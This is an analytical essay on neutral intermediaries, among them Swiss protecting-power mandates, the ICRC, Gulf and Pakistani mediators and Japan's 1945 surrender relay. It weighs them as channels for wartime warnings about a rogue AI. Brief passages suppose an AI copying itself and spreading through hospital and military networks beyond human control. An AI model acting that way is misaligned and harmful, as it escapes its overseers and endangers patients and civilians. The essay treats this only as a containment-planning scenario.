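Roth's complaint seems harder to answer than Pfister's because it concerns what Switzerland gives up to remain acceptable to Tehran. But it is hard to test, since Switzerland has had other reasons to stay on good terms with Iran. Hinshaw and colleagues reported that Swiss companies got an early start in the Iranian market when Washington lifted sanctions, and a former ambassador told them that carrying messages was also good for Swiss interests. Switzerland's intelligence service warned in 2025 that the mandate also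 makes Swiss staff more visible to hostile intelligence services, according to The Jerusalem Post (2025).

Pfister's claim that war makes the mandate superfluous is probably too strong. The embassy had no Swiss diplomats for about six weeks, but if the government's account is right, either side could still have sent a message on any of those days. The channel was also open on 27 February, though, and the United States and Israel attacked the next day. In January 2020 the United States and Iran apparently both wanted to stop, and each needed to know that the other did too, which they could learn through a relay. A relay can do much less to stop a government that has already decided to attack.

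## What can the Red Cross do between enemies?

The United States and Iran can use the Swiss channel to discuss any subject they choose. The ICRC focuses more narrowly on people harmed by war, but it talks to armed groups as well as governments and often has staff on both sides of a front.

The ICRC is an association under Swiss law, and its governing body, the Committee, is made up of Swiss citizens. Under Article 9 of the first three Geneva Conventions and Article 10 of the fourth, the treaties do not bar the ICRC or another impartial humanitarian body from doing humanitarian work if the belligerents consent. Lawyers call this a right of initiative, because the ICRC may offer its services without being asked. Article 3 extends the right to civil wars. Applying that article does not change the parties' legal status, so a government can accept an offer without recognising the rebels.

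In wars between states the ICRC has firmer rights, which it holds even when it isn't standing in for a missing protecting power. Its delegates may visit prisoners of war on the same terms as a protecting power's. Articles 122 and 123 of the prisoners' convention also require each belligerent to record whom it has captured and send the details to the prisoners' own country through the protecting powers and a central agency, which the ICRC runs. The agency also traces missing people.

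### Confidentiality

ICRC delegates report what they see in a prison to the authorities who run it, not to the public. A government that expects publicity about its prisons has a good reason to keep delegates out, while a private report does it little harm. An article written for the ICRC in The Jerusalem Post defends this approach as a choice of results over rhetoric. Confidentiality covers what delegates see and what the parties tell them, but the ICRC can still state the law in public. The same article points out that the ICRC condemned hostage-taking in Gaza as illegal from the first day.

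Silence has done the ICRC a good deal of harm. Bugnion recounts that after the Second World War, critics accused it of failing to denounce the Nazi concentration camps. The Soviet Union and its allies wanted to dissolve it and give its functions to the League of Red Cross Societies, and its standing recovered only with the 1949 conference that adopted the Conventions.

Confidentiality does not always secure access, either. Hamas never let the ICRC visit the hostages it took on 7 October 2023, and when the Jerusalem Post article appeared, delegates had not seen Palestinians in Israeli detention for 15 months. A promise of silence reassures a captor who fears bad publicity, but it does much less for one who gains from secrecy itself, as Hamas did while nobody knew where the hostages were. A military with a compromised data centre would probably worry about both bad publicity and losing the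 advantage of secrecy.

### Who does what in a prisoner release

In May 2026, after 14 weeks of talks, Yemen's government and Saudi Arabia signed a prisoner deal in Amman with the Houthis, the armed movement that controls Yemen's capital, Sanaa. According to South24 Center's *Houthi-Linked Terror and Drug Convicts Stall Yemen Prisoner Swap* (2026), the Houthis said they would free 580 people, including seven Saudis and 20 Sudanese, in return for about 1,100 of their own. An earlier understanding, reached in Muscat in December 2025, covered about 2,900 detainees but stalled over lists and names.

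The parties draw up the lists of detainees to be freed. The ICRC then meets each detainee in private to check who they are and whether they want to go, carries out medical checks, arranges flights and other transport, and helps them reach their families. It won't publish the lists or confirm a name. According to the ICRC's *Yemen* (2026), a page of frequently asked questions, the organization also has no influence over who is freed or when, and takes no part in political negotiations.

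That last claim is hard to reconcile with other ICRC statements. Its news release on the day of the deal, also headed *Yemen* (2026), says the ICRC co-chaired the Amman negotiations with the UN envoy's office, and elsewhere the ICRC says it "brokered" earlier exchanges in Yemen. Perhaps the ICRC means that it chairs talks about releases but leaves the bargaining to the parties. Even so, it is more closely involved in the negotiations than the questions page implies.

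The exchange was due to begin on 11 July. The day before, both sides announced a postponement and blamed each other, as Sameai and Abushamala (2026) report in *UN envoy says Yemen parties renew commitment to delayed prisoner exchange*. According to South24 Center, one government account attributed the delay to a Houthi demand that the group's delegation in Tehran fly home on an Iranian aircraft. The Houthis said the government had refused to add more names.

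By then families of people killed in bombings and assassinations were protesting in southern Yemen, because the lists reportedly included some of the killers. The families asked the ICRC, among others, to remove those names. The ICRC had no say over who was on the lists, and under its own rules it could not tell the families whether the killers were listed.

The truce that had held since 2022 collapsed that same month. The Houthis later released two groups of detainees on their own initiative. ICRC staff interviewed the first group of 159 before they left, and the ICRC stressed that it had played no part in choosing them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Houthis release 159 detainees in Sanaa*. The second release freed 600 members of government forces. The Houthis' prisoner official accused Saudi Arabia that day of blocking all progress, according to The New Arab's *Yemen's Houthis free 600 pro-government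 fighters, ICRC says*, so the negotiated exchange was apparently still stuck. The ICRC could make a release safer, but it could not make either side complete an exchange, which is what matching AI shutdowns would be.

In Gaza, too, the ICRC carried out agreements it had not negotiated. Under them, it had helped release 148 hostages and 1,709 detainees before the large exchange of October 2025. It objects to the suggestion that it only provides transport, and Deccan Herald's *What is the Red Cross's role in Israel-Hamas exchanges* cites its claim that it also does less visible diplomatic work. During the 2023 releases, some Israelis complained that it should have done more for those still in captivity. It replied that it "cannot force its way in" and did not know where the hostages were, according to the BBC's *Israel-Gaza war*. The reply seems fair, since no belligerent had given it the power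 to do what the critics asked.

### The ships bound for Cuba

The ICRC came closest to checking a strategic promise during the Cuban missile crisis. *The ICRC and the 1962 Cuban missile crisis* (Fischer, 2001) reconstructs the episode from American, Soviet and UN documents and the papers of the ICRC's envoy.

On 22 October 1962 President Kennedy announced a naval blockade to stop more Soviet weapons from reaching Cuba, where American aircraft had photographed nuclear missile sites. Three days later a senior ICRC official told the UN's Geneva office that the ICRC's president, Léopold Boissier, wished to help the UN Secretary-General, U Thant, in any way he could. On 26 October U Thant suggested to the Soviet delegate that Washington might suspend the blockade for two or three weeks if delegates from neutral countries, or the ICRC, checked that ships arriving in Cuba carried no arms. Fischer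 found that the proposal was U Thant's and that Boissier had probably inspired it, although Western journalists later supposed that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had asked for the Red Cross so that the inspections would look humanitarian.

On 28 October, Kennedy and Khrushchev agreed through direct messages that the Soviet Union would withdraw its missiles and the United States would not invade Cuba. The Americans still wanted assurance that new missiles would not arrive once they lifted the blockade. On 29 October the Soviet side said it would let Red Cross representatives board its ships, and Washington agreed, provided that every inspector was Swiss. Boissier accepted in principle that afternoon. *Cable from Swiss observer at the United Nations (Thalmann)* (1962) relayed the news to Switzerland by the next morning.

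Boissier required a formal request from all three governments, including Cuba's. He also needed the Committee's approval. At its meetings on 31 October and 1 November, some members rejected outright the UN's request for about 30 inspectors, but the Committee eventually backed Boissier and chose Paul Rüegger, a former ICRC president, to negotiate in New York.

The ICRC said its motives were to keep the peace and spare humanity from suffering. It could cite principles the Red Cross movement had adopted the year before, which included promoting lasting peace between peoples. Boissier also seems to have wanted a more active role for his organisation.

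Rüegger met U Thant on 6 November and offered terms that limited the ICRC's responsibility for the result. The ICRC would recruit the inspectors, who would work from neutral ships under UN instructions and supervision. If they could not do their job, they would report that to UN headquarters. The Americans produced a list of Swedish ships to charter.

The plan failed because the inspectors could not start in time. On 7 November the Soviet negotiator told Rüegger that the blockade was illegal and that he saw no need for inspections after 10 November, when the last missiles were due to leave. Rüegger said he needed "a good week" to get the inspectors working.

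Cuba had already slowed the process. Khrushchev had accepted Kennedy's terms without telling Fidel Castro, who was furious and refused any inspection on Cuban territory, including in its ports. Castro did not object to checks on the high seas.

Meanwhile the superpowers had found a simpler way to verify the withdrawal. Soviet ships carried the missiles out uncovered on deck, and starting on 7 November the US Navy came alongside to count and photograph them. American aircraft kept watching the island. Rüegger had fully negotiated his terms by the time he flew home on 10 November, but no inspectors had been sent to sea.

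The ICRC's president said yes within hours, but the arrangements took about eleven days, and by then the two governments no longer needed them. Those governments were not at war and could talk to each other throughout. Warring states could hardly let the enemy's navy come alongside their ships, so they would have more use for neutral inspectors, but they would probably take even longer to agree on them.

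The Swiss foreign minister, Friedrich Traugott Wahlen, was uneasy about the plan. Willy Bretscher, a member of parliament, argued in the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* that a political mission would endanger the neutrality on which the ICRC's humanitarian work depended, and that neutral states should carry out the inspections instead. But in the Swiss Foreign Ministry's *Note for the Division of International Organizations* (1962), the federal police chief mentions press reports that many Swiss had volunteered as inspectors.

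The ICRC later adopted a rule that it would lend its good offices in response to similar requests only if there was a danger of nuclear war, the UN had declared itself unable to intervene, the mission would be effective and consistent with Red Cross principles, and all the parties accepted the ICRC's conditions.

### The digital emblem

A red cross on a hospital roof shows pilots that the law protects the building. The hospital's servers have no such mark to show hackers, so the ICRC has been working since 2020 on a digital equivalent. Its chosen design, the Authentic Digital Emblem (ADEM), marks a protected system with a cryptographic signature, which is data that only the holder of a secret key can produce but others can check. Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* reports that ADEM would certify systems belonging to the ICRC, the national Red Cross and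 Red Crescent societies, and military and civilian health services.

The ICRC presented a prototype, developed with the Swiss university ETH Zurich, at the CERN laboratory in Geneva on 9 July 2026. Several national societies had already tried it. But testing will take several more years, and two standards bodies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the Internet Engineering Task Force, still have to settle the technical details. A report listed in the ITU's work programme, *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems*, is not due until January 2028.

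States must also give the emblem legal force, either by amending a technical annex to the 1977 Protocol or by negotiating a new protocol, which would take longer. An international Red Cross conference encouraged this work by consensus in 2024, according to the ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*, but that is still far from a treaty.

The digital emblem works only on an attacker who reads it and chooses to obey the law, and a rogue AI might do neither. It would not block an attack, and the ICRC's *IHLs lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem* (2026) describes it as "not a cybersecurity tool". It could be more useful to engineers fighting a rogue AI. If they had to cut off networks quickly, a verified emblem would show them which systems were keeping patients alive. If the AI was running on those systems too, they would still have to choose between leaving it connected and putting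 patients at risk.

### Would a rogue AI mandate fit?

The best argument for giving the ICRC the job of relaying warnings is that its delegates already deal with both sides in many wars, so it would not have to build those relationships during the emergency. The ICRC says that it and National Societies deliver hundreds of thousands of messages a year between separated relatives. Its confidentiality would suit a government that did not want to admit publicly that it had lost control of an AI. The ICRC has also urged states to consider whether existing law guards well enough against increasingly autonomous cyber capabilities, according to CADE's *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations*.

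The ICRC's legal mandate is poorly suited to this role, though. The right of initiative covers humanitarian work, and a request to switch off an enemy's data centre is humanitarian only in light of the consequences of refusing it. Under the rule adopted after Cuba, the ICRC could act only if the AI threatened to bring about a nuclear war, and then only after the UN had declared itself unable to help. Every party would also have to consent first, which can take a long time, judging by the Cuban episode.

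The ICRC would also need outside experts, because interviewing prisoners does little to prepare its staff to read server logs or decide whether a model has copied itself. It could borrow engineers, as it did for the emblem, but Rüegger wanted a week just to deploy people to look for weapons on ships. A government might also hesitate to hand over sensitive evidence, because in 2022 hackers broke into servers holding the ICRC's data on more than 515,000 people.

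Bretscher's objection is the hardest to answer. If the ICRC delivered a warning that turned out to be a trick, the deceived army might shut its prisons to delegates, and prisoners who had nothing to do with it would lose their visits. In 1962 the Committee was willing to take such a risk to help avert a nuclear war. The risk would be much harder to justify for a suspected AI incident that neither side could confirm.

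The ICRC could more easily defend a warning limited to civilian harm. It could tell both sides that an AI system was spreading through hospital networks and ask them to disconnect those networks safely, since protecting the sick is already its job. Asking an army to switch off the computers that plan its air strikes would be harder to justify on those grounds, even if the same AI was running on them.

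## Why do warring states accept one go-between and refuse another?

A long record of neutrality does not guarantee that both sides will accept a go-between. Ukraine broke off diplomatic relations with Russia after the February 2022 invasion and asked Switzerland to be its protecting power in Moscow. On 10 August, the Swiss foreign ministry said that Switzerland and Ukraine had finished negotiating the mandate, which still needed Russia's consent, according to European Pravda's *Switzerland Agrees to Represent Ukraine in Russia, but Moscow Hostile* (2022). Russia refused the next day.

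### The Swiss offer

The details of the mandate are secret. Swissinfo's *Russia rejects protecting power mandate agreed by Switzerland and Ukraine* cites Swiss public radio as saying the mandate's main purpose was to let Ukrainians living in Russia get consular help from the Swiss embassy. The Swiss had also asked Moscow about representing Russian interests in Ukraine.

Ivan Nechayev, a Russian foreign ministry spokesman, said Switzerland "has lost its neutrality" by joining the sanctions on Russia, according to TASS's *Switzerland cannot represent Ukrainian interests after losing neutrality*. He said Moscow had already told the Swiss this, and he took their continued negotiations with Kyiv as confirmation that they did not care about Russia's interests.

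In *Clarity and guidance on neutrality policy* (October 2022), the Swiss government argued that the law of neutrality restricts military support but does not in itself forbid economic sanctions, even those the UN has not adopted. A neutral state that limits exports of militarily useful goods to one belligerent must also limit them to the other, so Switzerland restricted some exports to Ukraine when it adopted the EU's sanctions on Russia. It also closed its airspace to military flights for either side and refused to let Germany and Denmark pass Swiss-made war materiel to Ukraine.

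The Swiss probably have the better legal argument, but it didn't help them because a host state can refuse a protecting power without a good reason.

Switzerland had earlier acted as if sanctions could cost it a role as go-between. In 2011 it declined to join the EU's oil embargo on Iran or its sanctions on Iran's central bank, and the Federal Council names the Tehran mandate as a key factor. This supports at least part of Senator Roth's complaint that the mandate makes Switzerland softer on Iran. In 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, Switzerland adopted only the EU sanctions tied directly to the annexation. It was chairing the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) that year and wanted both sides to see it as a credible mediator. By 2022 it no longer held the chair, the war was far larger, and Russia seemed less willing to negotiate, so the Federal Council adopted the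 EU's sanctions.

### The Georgia mandates

Russia and Georgia broke off relations after a short war in August 2008. Switzerland has represented each country in the other's capital since March 2009, and both mandates were still running in February 2026, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Bilateral relations Switzerland–Russia* (2026). Russia was therefore still using Switzerland as a protecting power more than three years after declaring that Switzerland was no longer neutral.

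In practice the Swiss do fairly little of the work. Russia and Georgia each handle consular and administrative matters with their own staff, in interests sections under Swiss protection (DW, *Moscow*, 2022). If Russia ended the arrangement, it could lose its section in Tbilisi. Russia lost nothing it already had by refusing the Ukrainian mandate, and the refusal let it punish Switzerland for the sanctions.

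Switzerland also took some care to keep its Georgian mandate. It did not join other European countries in expelling Russian diplomats in March 2022. The Federal Council said that it expels diplomats only for reasons of internal security, but added that staying out of the expulsions had kept the Swiss embassy in Moscow open and so preserved the mandate for Georgia.

Russia's objection doesn't seem to cover every kind of Swiss help. Russian and Ukrainian delegations met in Geneva in February 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Russia and Ukraine agree to large exchange of prisoners of war* (2026). Hosting talks is a much smaller role than representing Ukraine in Moscow, and Russia could accept it without taking back what it had said about Swiss neutrality.

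### What other states had to offer

Much of the mediation in Ukraine and the Middle East has gone to states that, unlike Switzerland, are not permanently neutral. Of these, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) has probably helped free the most people. On 23 October 2026 Russia and Ukraine each released 270 captives after Emirati mediation, which brought the running total to 8,537 people in 27 exchanges, according to The National's *Russia and Ukraine exchange 540 captives after latest UAE mediation* (2026). The total was 4,955 in early February.

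Russia's defence ministry and the Ukrainian office that handles prisoners of war both credited the UAE for its part in the October exchange, according to International Business Times Australia's *Soldiers Held for Years Freed in Russia-Ukraine Prisoner Swap*. The UAE mostly gains international standing from this role. Its foreign ministry, in *Latest UAE Mediation Efforts Succeed with Exchange of 314 Captives* (2026), noted that the February exchange coincided with talks between Russia, Ukraine and the United States in Abu Dhabi, and took those talks as a sign of international confidence in the country.

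Turkey is a less obvious choice for Russia, because it belongs to NATO and has sold armed drones to Ukraine. But by the Federal Council's count, it was the only NATO member that had not joined the sanctions on Russia as of October 2022. It hosted Russian and Ukrainian negotiators in Istanbul in March 2022, though they reached no peace agreement, and later that year it helped inspect grain ships. When the two sides met in Istanbul again on 16 May 2025, they agreed to exchange 1,000 prisoners each and did so within ten days. Turkey kept its Russian gas and trade throughout, and it gained a say in a war on the other side of the Black Sea.

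Qatar can reach people whom other governments won't meet. It has hosted Hamas's political office since 2012, and it also hosts the largest American military base in the Middle East. In November 2023 Qatar helped arrange a week-long truce in Gaza, during which Hamas and its allies freed 105 hostages and Israel freed 240 Palestinian prisoners. A month earlier it had arranged for Russia to return four Ukrainian children to their families. Qatar also mediated a 2023 deal that unfroze $6 billion of Iranian money in exchange for the release of Americans held in Iran, as Swissinfo's *As Middle East conflict rages, Swiss tradition of uniting adversaries is changing* (2026) recounts. Qatar is small and rich and has much larger neighbours, so its main reward for mediating is presumably that Washington has more reason to protect it.

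Oman did something similar with the Houthis, whose negotiators have long lived in Muscat. On 6 May 2025 it announced a ceasefire between the Houthis and the United States, ending about seven weeks of American air strikes on Yemen. Oman also carried messages between Washington and Tehran until just before the 2026 war. It shares a border with Yemen and the Strait of Hormuz with Iran, so it has a strong interest in keeping both conflicts from escalating.

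Pakistan had an even more immediate interest, because the closure of the Strait of Hormuz drove up oil prices and hurt its already weak economy, and it repeatedly called for the strait to reopen, according to Infobae's *Pakistán ratificó su rol diplomático entre Estados Unidos e Irán* (2026). Its mediation produced the April 2026 ceasefire, 39 days into the war. It then hosted the first direct talks between the two sides in Islamabad. Those talks failed, but the memorandum that the United States and Iran signed in June is named after the city.

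Iran and the United States both had some reason to distrust Pakistan as a mediator. Welti, the former Swiss ambassador, points out that Pakistan bombed Iranian territory in January 2024, killing at least nine people, and that it had helped the Afghan Taliban against American troops. He was arguing for a larger Swiss role, so he had reason to stress Pakistan's faults. But if he is right about the distrust, Iran and the United States accepted a mediator that neither fully trusted.

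### Which conditions matter

These cases suggest four conditions for acceptance, some more important than others. A go-between needs access to both leaderships, and each side should want something from it. It should also be discreet and should not have imposed sanctions on either side.

Access to senior leaders seems close to indispensable for a go-between. Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, and its army chief, Asim Munir, stay in close contact with the governments involved, according to the country's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar. Abbasi (2026) reports in *Pakistan offers to host fresh US-Iran peace talks in Islamabad* that Sharif met the Iranian president in Tehran on 4 December 2026 and again offered to host talks. A state that can speak only to junior officials could still deliver a letter, but it might wait a long time for someone with the authority to answer.

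But access doesn't guarantee agreement. In November, Dar said that Iran had cut its proposed timeline for reopening the Strait of Hormuz from seven days to two and that Washington had not replied, according to Report's *Pakistan continues diplomatic efforts to resolve US–Iran conflict* (2026). He blamed the delay on the American midterm elections.

Dar's remark also suggests that discretion matters less than diplomats often claim. He told journalists about one side's offer while the other side was still considering it, and Iran apparently did not object and may even have wanted the offer known. But a mediator's record in peace talks may not show whether it could keep quiet about something as embarrassing as a rogue AI.

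The United States is a large exception to the rule that sanctions disqualify a go-between. It has imposed heavy sanctions on Russia and supplied arms to Ukraine, yet Russia accepts it as a mediator. American envoys ran the talks in Abu Dhabi in November 2026, while Moscow still did not want European governments in the direct negotiations, according to The Korea Times. Russia probably accepts Washington because it can offer things Russia wants, including relief from those sanctions. Switzerland could also lift its sanctions, but that would be worth much less to Moscow. Sanctions therefore seem to disqualify a go-between mainly when the sanctioned state doesn't need its help.

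So what each side wants from the go-between probably matters most, though the evidence for this comes largely from mediators that succeeded. Governments seldom announce the offers they turn down, so a country could meet all four conditions and still be ignored without outsiders hearing of it. In 2019 Washington agreed to a Swiss mandate that Venezuela never approved, and that case is known mainly because one side had already accepted.

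### When usefulness isn't enough

The strongest version of this argument is that usefulness matters more than legal neutrality. The Swiss Federal Council partly accepts this. It wrote in 2022 that neutrality was "no longer an absolute requirement" for good offices, though it thought neutrality still made Swiss efforts more credible.

The restoration of relations between Iran and Saudi Arabia in 2023 fits the argument well. Switzerland was already the protecting power for each country in the other, but China mediated the agreement, after earlier work by Oman and Iraq, and the Swiss had no part in it. Fabian Molina, a Swiss Social Democrat, told Swissinfo at the time that China "carries more weight". This doesn't quite show that neutrality failed, since a protecting power's job is to manage a break in relations rather than end it.

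The attacks on Qatar are harder to explain. On 9 September 2025 Israel bombed a building in Doha where Hamas leaders were meeting to discuss an American ceasefire proposal. The strike killed five members of Hamas and a Qatari security officer but missed the senior leaders. Israel had relied on Qatar for almost two years to negotiate the release of hostages, yet it attacked the people on the other side of the negotiation while they were Qatar's guests.

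Qatar kept its role as a mediator despite the strike. The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, apologised to his Qatari counterpart on 29 September in a call from the White House, and President Trump signed an order promising to treat an armed attack on Qatar as a threat to American security. On 8 October Israel and Hamas agreed to the first phase of a ceasefire that Qatar had helped mediate with Egypt, Turkey and the United States. Qatar's usefulness hadn't prevented the strike, but it probably explains why the Americans worked so hard to repair the diplomatic damage.

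Iran did much the same in 2026. After the American and Israeli attack, it fired missiles and drones at several Gulf states, including Qatar and Oman, which had both mediated for it. Qatar's foreign minister said his country would not mediate while Iran was attacking it, according to Swissinfo. By June Qatar was mediating again, alongside Pakistan.

In both cases the mediator returned within months, which is soon enough for a peace process but too late for anyone who needed to send an urgent warning while the missiles were falling. Legal neutrality might not have protected Qatar, but distance would have. Switzerland is far from the Gulf, and by its own account its channel to Tehran stayed open.

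Accepted mediators also struggle to get the parties to carry out their agreements. After the Abu Dhabi talks in November 2026, Russia and Ukraine announced a prisoner exchange that the American negotiator Jared Kushner expected to be their biggest. On 2 December Russia's chief negotiator, Vladimir Medinsky, said he had handed over a list of 1,175 prisoners a week earlier and had still not received Ukraine's full lists, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russia Handed Ukraine List of 1,175 Prisoners Week Ago* (2026). This is only one side's account, but neither side disputes that both had wanted the exchange in November.

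### Choosing a relay for AI warnings

If two states waited for a war before choosing a mediator they both accepted, that mediator would have the right political contacts, as Pakistan did in 2026, but would be unprepared to handle technical evidence. It would need engineers who understood the evidence and a way to prove which government had sent the evidence. Even in ordinary diplomacy, Pakistan took almost six weeks to arrive at a ceasefire, though it had the advantage of already representing Iran in Washington.

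States could also name a neutral in peacetime and train its staff, but one of them may refuse it when war comes, as Russia refused Switzerland. A neutral cannot easily promise to stay acceptable, because it doesn't know what the war will be about or how its own voters will react. Before the Swiss vote of September 2026, Moscow urged voters to accept a proposed ban on sanctions that lack UN approval, according to The Straits Times' *Swiss voters reject bid to enshrine stricter neutrality by big margin*. After voters rejected it, Foreign Minister Cassis said that Switzerland would keep deciding on sanctions case by case, according to Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026). No government can therefore be sure in advance whether the Swiss will sanction it.

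Still, naming a neutral in advance may be less risky than the refusal of 2022 suggests. Russia rejected a new mandate in the middle of a war. It did not cancel its old one with Georgia, and Iran and the United States kept their Swiss channel when they went to war with each other. These are only two cases, and Russia and Georgia have not fought since 2008. But they suggest that a relay is more likely to survive if it is already working before the war and if each government would lose something by closing it. A neutral named in a treaty but never used would be much easier to reject.

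The law of neutrality would probably not be the main obstacle. In the Federal Council's view, it applies to a cyber operation only if the operation occurs during an armed conflict between states, is equivalent to direct military action, and is attributable to a state. An attack by a rogue AI that no government controls would seem to fail the last test, so the neutral's engineers could perhaps help both sides contain the AI without breaking that law. One belligerent might still object that they were repairing the enemy's military computers, and could refuse to deal with the neutral for that reason alone.

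## How did Japan's surrender pass through Switzerland and Sweden in 1945?

By August 1945 Japan and the United States had been at war for more than three and a half years, and neither had an embassy in the other's capital. When Japan decided to surrender, it telegraphed its legations in neutral Switzerland and Sweden. Officials in Bern, Tokyo and Washington recorded the times of most of the steps that followed, so we know fairly precisely how long the relay took.

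On 26 July the United States, Britain and China issued the Potsdam Declaration, which demanded that Japan's armed forces surrender unconditionally. Japan had been asking the Soviet Union, with which it was still at peace, to help end the war. That hope ended on 9 August, when Soviet troops attacked the Japanese in Manchuria. The United States dropped the second atomic bomb on Nagasaki the same day, and early the next morning the Emperor sided with the ministers who wanted to accept the Declaration.

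### The offer and the reply

On 10 August, Japan sent two almost identical notes accepting the Potsdam Declaration on the understanding that it did not prejudice the Emperor's prerogatives as a sovereign ruler. In one, Japan asked Switzerland to inform the United States and China, and in the other it asked Sweden to inform Britain and the Soviet Union. Japan's National Diet Library holds both texts.

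The Swedish foreign minister, Östen Undén, urgently called in the British and Soviet envoys. According to NZETC, a New Zealand collection of digitised texts, the interim English translation made in Stockholm referred to a change in the Emperor's "sovereignty", where the official English text has "prerogatives". The two words could mean quite different things, and they appeared in Japan's only condition for surrender.

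Shunichi Kase, the Japanese minister in Bern, brought the offer to the Swiss foreign ministry that evening, according to Swissinfo (2025). Grässli, the Swiss chargé d'affaires in Washington, then passed it to the US secretary of state, James Byrnes.

Byrnes wanted the other Allies to join his reply. *Addison to Commonwealth Government* (1945) quotes his message to London, which asked for a quick answer so that the fighting could end and fewer people would die. Washington adopted changes the British suggested. The reply put the Emperor's authority under an Allied supreme commander from the moment of surrender and left Japan's eventual form of government to its people, without accepting or rejecting Japan's condition.

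An American official left the reply with Grässli on the morning of 11 August. Matthews records in *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* that he rang Grässli at 10:46 to add that Washington expected a prompt answer.

### The timetable

All times in the table are Washington time, which was five hours behind Bern and thirteen behind Tokyo. The Bern times come mainly from Swiss archive files that Mertens used in *Franz Fassbind, Walter Stucki und die Kapitulation Japans 1945*, and the Tokyo arrival time comes from the National Diet Library's telegrams. The first entry comes from the U.S. State Department's *The surrender of Japan*.

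| Washington time | Event | Transmission since last entry | Decision since last entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Aug, 17:29 | Washington logs a telegram on the surrender from its minister in Bern | | |
| 11 Aug, 10:46 | Grässli has the Allied reply | | 17 h 17 min |
| 11 Aug, 16:05 | The reply reaches Bern | 5 h 19 min | |
| 11 Aug, 16:25 | The Swiss inform Kase | 20 min | |
| 11 Aug, 18:24 | Kase's telegram leaves for Tokyo | 1 h 59 min | |
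| 12 Aug, 05:40 | The foreign ministry in Tokyo logs the reply | 11 h 16 min | |
| 14 Aug, about 10:00 | Tokyo sends its acceptance | | about 52 h |
| 14 Aug, 13:50 | Kase telephones to say the answer has arrived in cipher | about 4 h | |
| 14 Aug, 15:10 | Kase hands the deciphered text to the Swiss | 1 h 20 min | |
| 14 Aug, 16:12 | The Swiss cable it to their legation in Washington | 1 h 2 min | |
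| 14 Aug, 16:22 | The full text has reached the New York receiving station | 10 min | |

The time when Tokyo sent the acceptance is the least certain entry, because it is based on the assumption that the telegram left soon after the ministers finished signing the Emperor's rescript at about 11 p.m. Tokyo time.

Messages were in transit for about 25 of the 95 hours in the table, and the governments took the other 70 or so to decide. The table leaves out the offer's journey, which took most of a day. Tokyo sent the offer on the morning of 10 August, when it was still the evening of 9 August in Washington. Including that journey, the three messages spent nearly two days in transit.

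The Swiss foreign ministry caused little of this delay. It told Kase about the Allied reply within 20 minutes. It gave the text of Japan's acceptance to the American minister in Bern, Leland Harrison, 15 minutes after Kase handed it over, and forwarded it in about an hour. The slowest part was the radio link between Bern and Tokyo. Kase sent the Allied reply in plain English, so nobody had to decipher it, but the Japanese station asked for a repeat and didn't confirm good reception until the next morning.

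The link was slower after the surrender. Kase forwarded Washington's instructions for stopping the fighting at 4:30 a.m. Bern time on 15 August, and they reached Tokyo 22 hours later.

Several enciphered telegrams arrived for the Japanese legation on 14 August, and Walter Stucki, the senior official at the Swiss foreign ministry, could not tell whether the awaited reply was among them. According to Mertens, the Japanese still said at 2:30 p.m. that it was not.

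### What each side already knew

Neither government learned the main news from the Swiss. Domei, the Japanese news agency, broadcast Japan's surrender offer on 10 August, and American monitors picked it up at about 7:30 a.m. Washington time. President Truman and his advisers began discussing a reply before the official note reached them.

American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic cipher for years, and in July they had followed Tokyo's telegrams to its ambassador in Moscow about Soviet mediation. They intercepted the enciphered surrender offer of 10 August shortly before Domei broadcast it, and could read it without help from the Swiss.

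The Americans also used radio to get their reply to Japan quickly. *America at war! (1941-1945)* reprints a letter in which Byrnes told the secretary of war that the Japanese people should know about their government's offer and the Allied answer. American stations began broadcasting both at noon on 11 August, which was 1 a.m. in Tokyo. Japan's ministers could discuss the reply almost 18 hours before their foreign ministry logged the official copy. The slow telegram probably delayed the decision very little, since the ministers were already arguing about what to do.

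On the afternoon of 12 August, opponents of surrender seemed to be gaining ground in the Japanese cabinet. According to postwar Japanese accounts, the foreign minister, Shigenori Togo, had the discussion adjourned on the grounds that the official reply had not yet come. It came at 6:40 p.m. Tokyo time. His deputy then arranged for the ministry to treat it as having arrived the next morning, which gave supporters of surrender another night to win people over.

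The surviving records fit this story. The National Diet Library has two copies of the same telegram, one marked as arriving on the evening of 12 August and the other at 7:40 a.m. on 13 August. Domei reported that the official text had arrived on 13 August, but Mertens shows from the Swiss files that it must have come earlier. The cabinet could know what the Allies had said without having to answer until the note officially arrived.

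The U.S. Naval Institute's *Japan's Surrender* (1945) notes that fighting continued through most of the three days between the Allied reply and Japan's final acceptance. American bombers burned much of Kumagaya, a city north-west of Tokyo, on the night the acceptance was on its way to Bern. A faster link might have saved some people there, though an earlier decision in Tokyo would have saved many more.

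In a further note of 14 August, Japan asked the Allies to allow a reasonable interval before the ceasefire, because the Emperor's order could not quickly reach some of its forces in remote places.

### Why the official note still mattered

The Americans had good reason not to rely on Japanese radio. In late July, Japan's cabinet had agreed to say nothing publicly about the Potsdam Declaration while it waited to hear from Moscow. According to the CIA's *Memoranda for the President*, a collection of wartime intelligence reports with later notes, the press and radio reported this as "silent contempt" for the Allied terms. Prime Minister Kantaro Suzuki then confirmed that reading under pressure from the military. Japanese officials in Switzerland told the Americans not to take the broadcasts too seriously, because the real answer would come through an official channel.

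An intercepted telegram was better evidence of what Tokyo intended, but it was only an instruction to an envoy, and Tokyo could cancel it before he delivered the message. Washington also could not quote the telegram without revealing that it had broken the cipher.

Once Kase handed over the acceptance, withdrawing it became much harder. According to the text, printed in the Swiss documents series as Dodis' *Übergabe der japanischen Antwort zur Potsdamer Deklaration* (1997), the Emperor had issued a rescript accepting the terms, would authorise his government and military headquarters to sign the surrender, and was prepared to order all Japanese forces to stop fighting and give up their arms. Going back on this would have meant breaking a written promise to four governments, with Switzerland as a witness.

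Kase delivered the note at 4:10 a.m. Tokyo time. Rebel officers had seized the palace grounds that night and were searching for the recording of the Emperor's surrender speech. The coup failed a few hours later. Had it succeeded, its leaders would have had to repudiate a surrender Japan had already made.

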